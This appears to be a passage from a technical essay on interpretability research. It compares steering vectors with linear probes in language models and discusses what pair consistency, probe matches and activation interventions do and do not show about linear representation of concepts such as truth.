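A comparison of prompts also weakens the causal reading. The researchers computed steering vectors from the same questions with seven kinds of prompt, some of which opened with an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour. Instructions and worked examples made the individual difference vectors agree much more closely. For some of these prompts, the average over ten pairs had a cosine above 0.95 with the average over the full set in most datasets. But no kind of prompt produced clearly better steering than the others. An instruction can add the same component to every difference vector, whatever the question, which raises the agreement without bringing the steering vector closer to what drives the model's answer.

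Cosine similarities between the vectors from different prompts ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, although the vectors had similar average effects and tended to work on the same datasets. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a vector is the model's only direction for a behaviour.

### What the logistic regression added

*Understanding Unreliability* also examined whether the separation between the two classes predicts how easily a dataset can be steered. It measured separation with the discriminability index d′, the distance between the two classes' average scores divided by their typical standard deviation. Along the mean difference, the classes were far apart in easily steered datasets and overlapped in the others.

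A logistic regression trained on 500 examples per class found directions along which the two classes hardly overlapped, even in datasets where steering worked poorly. The d′ along these directions was still lower for those datasets, and it correlated significantly with d′ along the mean difference. This could mean that the model encodes some behaviours in a form that a classifier can read but that adding a constant vector can't change.

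The lack of overlap in the projections is weak evidence that all pairs share the direction, because the probe was trained on the same examples. A probe in 4,096 dimensions can separate 1,000 training examples however they are labeled. Scores on new examples would be more informative.

The study also found that adding the steering vector d to the negative examples moved them onto the positive ones along the probe's direction. This would happen with any probe weights w, because adding d raises every score by w · d, which is exactly the gap between the two classes' average scores. The shift would have looked the same even if the probe were useless for predicting the model's behaviour. The study did not steer with the probe weights, so it can't show which of the two directions affects the output more.

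### The same correlation in newer models

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, repeated the test on six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models with 38 datasets about personas, truthfulness and safety. They computed the steering vector on half of each dataset and tested it on the rest at several strengths. They measured steerability as the slope of the average effect against strength.

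The correlation between pair agreement and steerability ranged from 0.63 in Llama 3.1 8B to 0.82 in Gemma 3 4B, so agreement accounts for roughly 40 to 67% of the variance in steerability. For all models together, the correlation was 0.65 with differences between datasets removed and 0.68 with differences between layers removed. A signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the mean difference divided by the total variance within the classes, correlated slightly more strongly with steerability, at 0.74 in both cases. This ratio doesn't use the pairing, so knowing which examples belong together may add little when predicting steerability, though it is essential for the claim that every pair shares a direction.

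To learn why these measures work, they built artificial representations from a known concept direction and many unrelated features. Pair agreement had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the cosine between the mean difference and the true direction. They conclude that steering works to the extent that the mean difference recovers the true direction.

The simulation makes that conclusion plausible but doesn't test it. Its unrelated features scatter the pairs and add error to their average, so agreement and recovery must rise and fall together. In a real dataset, every pair can share a confound, such as a difference in length, and the pairs would then agree closely on the wrong direction. Bhattarai and Alhanai also point out that their results on language models are only correlational.

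### Separable, directional and additive representation

Terms from a study of image models help to state what each of these measurements tests. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Do vision models know that three is three?*, distinguish three ways in which a representation can be linear:

- It is separable if a linear classifier can tell the values of the concept apart.
- It is directional if every pair's difference vector is a multiple of one vector v, where the multiple can vary from pair to pair.
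- It is additive if every pair's difference vector equals v itself.

The four invented pairs are separable but not directional. Pairs with the differences (1, 0) and (3, 0) are directional but not additive, so adding a fixed vector would overshoot for one pair or fall short for the other. Additive pairs are not always separable. Suppose a model represented each word with a single number, and the concept moved one word from 0 to 1 and another from 5 to 6. No threshold would put 0 and 5 on one side and 1 and 6 on the other.

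High probe accuracy on new examples is evidence that a concept is separable. The cosine similarity between the probe weights and the mean difference doesn't establish that the concept is also directional, because both vectors can be computed for any separable dataset.

Sonthalia and colleagues tested the directional kind in 46 image models. They paired similar images that differed in the concept, such as two and three raised fingers, and compared each pair's difference with the average difference of the other pairs. When all the pairs came from one kind of image, the average cosine was higher than for random pairs in 99.1% of tests. When the average came from one kind of image and the individual differences from another, such as handwritten digits and fingers, it was higher in only 52.2% of tests.

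In one model trained on labelled images, the step from two to three had an average cosine of 0.59 within pictures of fingers and 0.45 within handwritten digits, but neither direction detectably carried over to the other set. Pooling two such sets would hide the difference between their directions. The average of two perpendicular directions of equal length lies at 45 degrees to each, and a probe trained on both sets could closely match that average. A word list that mixes different kinds of pairs could give the same false impression of a single direction.

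### Making a model treat false statements as true

Even if all pairs share a direction, the model might not use it. Marks and Tegmark tested whether LLaMA-2 models use a direction for truth. They first looked for where a model stores whether a statement is true. They took a representation from a true statement, such as "The city of Toronto is in Canada", inserted it at the same position in a false one about Chicago, and checked whether the model became more likely to label the false statement as true. The positions that mattered included the last word of the statement and the full stop after it, where the model could have gathered information about the whole sentence.

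They then computed mean differences and trained logistic regression probes on true and false statements, for example about cities. To test the resulting directions, they gave the model statements about Spanish words, such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'", and asked it to label each one TRUE or FALSE. They added each direction to the representations of false statements at these positions and subtracted it from those of true ones.

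Their measure of the effect uses the probability of TRUE minus the probability of FALSE. If this difference averages −0.4 for false statements and 0.6 for true ones, and the intervention raises it to 0.3 for the false ones, the model has covered 0.7 of the gap. A value of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as real truths. Each cell gives the result for the probe weights first and for the mean difference second:

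| Training statements | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 / 0.77 | 0.19 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.58 | 0.99 / 0.89 |
| Cities, with negations | 0.33 / 0.85 | 0.52 / 0.97 | 0.61 / 0.81 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| "Larger than" | 0.28 / 0.71 | 0.27 / 0.79 | 0.61 / 0.67 | 0.96 / 1.01 |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 0.07 / 0.26 | 0.13 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.66 | 1.02 / 1.03 |
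| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 / 0.70 | 0.08 / 0.54 | 0.18 / 0.68 | 0.46 / 0.27 |

The two methods classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but the mean difference changed the 13-billion-parameter model's output far more. Its average effect over the four sets of true and false statements was 0.72, compared with 0.24 for the probe. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the averages were nearly equal, at about 0.83 and 0.79.

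### Why the steps had different lengths

The way Marks and Tegmark scaled the directions explains part of the gap. They scaled each one so that adding it would take the average false statement to the score of the average true statement, as measured by the probe in question. For the mean difference, this step is d itself. For probe weights w, it is the multiple of w that raises the probe's score by w · d:

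probe step = w (w · d) / ‖w‖².

This is the projection of d onto w, and its length is ‖d‖ times the cosine between the two directions. So the lower the cosine, the smaller the shift applied along the probe direction.

The mean difference is therefore the probe step plus a remainder perpendicular to w. If d is (1, 3) and w is (1, 0), the probe step is (1, 0) and the remainder is (0, 3). Adding either the mean difference or the probe step raises the probe's score by 1, but a model that relies only on the second entry will respond only to the mean difference. In the 13-billion-parameter model, adding the remainder to the probe step raised the effect of the city direction from 0.13 to 0.77, so most of the effect depended on a component that does not change the probe's score.

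The experiment is good evidence that the probe weights leave out something that matters for the output. It doesn't show that the mean difference is more effective per unit of length, because testing that would require steps of the same length. Even at a cosine of 0.94, which looks like a close match, the remainder is about a third as long as d.

### A direction that steers but misclassifies

For the last row of the table, Marks and Tegmark took nonfactual passages that ended in either the most likely next token or the 100th most likely one, and computed the mean difference between the two kinds. The resulting probe was poor at classifying statements as true or false, and it did worse than chance on some datasets in which true statements tended to be improbable. Yet adding its direction closed about 0.7 of the gap between false and true Spanish statements in both models.

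They suggest that one reason could be the correlation of 0.95 between truth and probability in the Spanish statements, which means a direction for probable text could have raised the model's confidence in TRUE without representing truth. The same could be partly true of the directions from factual statements. Negated statements such as "The Spanish word 'nariz' does not mean 'giraffe'" would make a stricter test, because truth and probability had a correlation of −0.89 in that dataset. A truth direction should still push the label towards TRUE there, while a direction for probable text should push it towards FALSE or have little effect.

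### The reproduction and a larger comparison

Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) repeated part of this experiment in *MURANO* to demonstrate their software for studying the inner workings of language models. Using the mean difference from cities and negated cities in the 13-billion-parameter model, they measured effects of 0.88 on false statements and 0.98 on true ones, compared with 0.85 and 0.97 in the original experiment.

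They also retrained both kinds of probe, logistic regression and mean difference, on two sets of statements and tested them on six datasets. The 24 resulting accuracies differed from those in the original study by at most 10.53 percentage points.

Bayat Makou and colleagues confirm that intervening with the mean difference has a strong effect. They report no intervention with logistic regression weights, so they do not confirm that the mean difference has a stronger effect than the probe. They also used the same model and the same kinds of statements, so their reproduction is more a check of the original code than a test of whether the result holds for other models and kinds of statements.

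AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues published in 2025, tests both detection and steering for many more concepts in Gemma 2 models. Mean differences and linear probes detected concepts about equally well, but mean differences steered the models better, and prompting steered them better than either.

### Whether a mismatch counts against linear representation

Probes and steering vectors arguably don't need to match, because they are used for different purposes. Marks and Tegmark, for example, use d to steer and to classify new kinds of statements, but when the test statements resemble the training statements, they multiply d by the inverse covariance and classify with S⁻¹d. The model may represent truth along d even though nuisance features make the best classifier point in a different direction.

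The reply is right that a low cosine alone is weak evidence against linear representation, and the steering results in the 13-billion-parameter model fit this account. But the account doesn't by itself explain why the probe weights worked almost as well in the larger model. The two directions may have been closer together there. Comparing their cosine in each model would test this.

But this reply is a problem for anyone who treats a close match as support for linear representation. If a low cosine doesn't count against the hypothesis, the cosine isn't a test of it. Converting the probe weights into their pattern before the comparison doesn't solve this, because the pattern can match the mean difference even when the pairs' differences point in different directions, as with the four scattered pairs at the start of this section.

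Pair consistency and interventions are stricter tests of the hypothesis. If the differences point in many directions even in carefully matched pairs, or if a direction from one kind of text has no counterpart in another, that is evidence against one shared direction, however well the probe works. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the researcher may have chosen the wrong layer, position or strength.

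### Evidence that would support the stronger claim

To show that a model represents a concept along one direction and uses it, a researcher would need a match between the concept direction and the probe weights, consistent pairs, and a successful intervention, all for the same concept, layer and model. The concept direction and the probe weights should be computed on separate halves of the data, and the comparison corrected for sampling error. To test consistency, the researcher would compare each pair's difference with the mean difference of other pairs, preferably from a different kind of text, and report the average cosine, the spread and the share below zero.

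The researcher should test the intervention on texts that were not used to find the direction. Adding the mean difference, the probe weights and a random vector, all scaled to the same length, would make their effects comparable. The researcher could also add only the part of the mean difference perpendicular to the probe weights. If that part changes the output as much as the whole vector does, the direction that the two methods share doesn't explain the change. The researcher should also count the texts whose outputs move the wrong way and check that unrelated outputs stay the same.

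If adding a vector changes the model's output, that shows only that the direction can affect the output, not that the model normally uses it. To test for normal use, a researcher can set the component along the direction to its average value in every text and check whether the model can still tell apart texts that differ in the concept. It could still do so, even if adding the vector changes its output, if it usually gets the same information from other parts of its activations.

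The 27 word concepts in LLaMA-2 come closest to having all three results: consistency, steering and the match. But Park and colleagues used unembedding vectors for the consistency and steering results, while Liu and colleagues reported the match for representations of the words. Computing all three from the same representations would take little more than the existing word lists.
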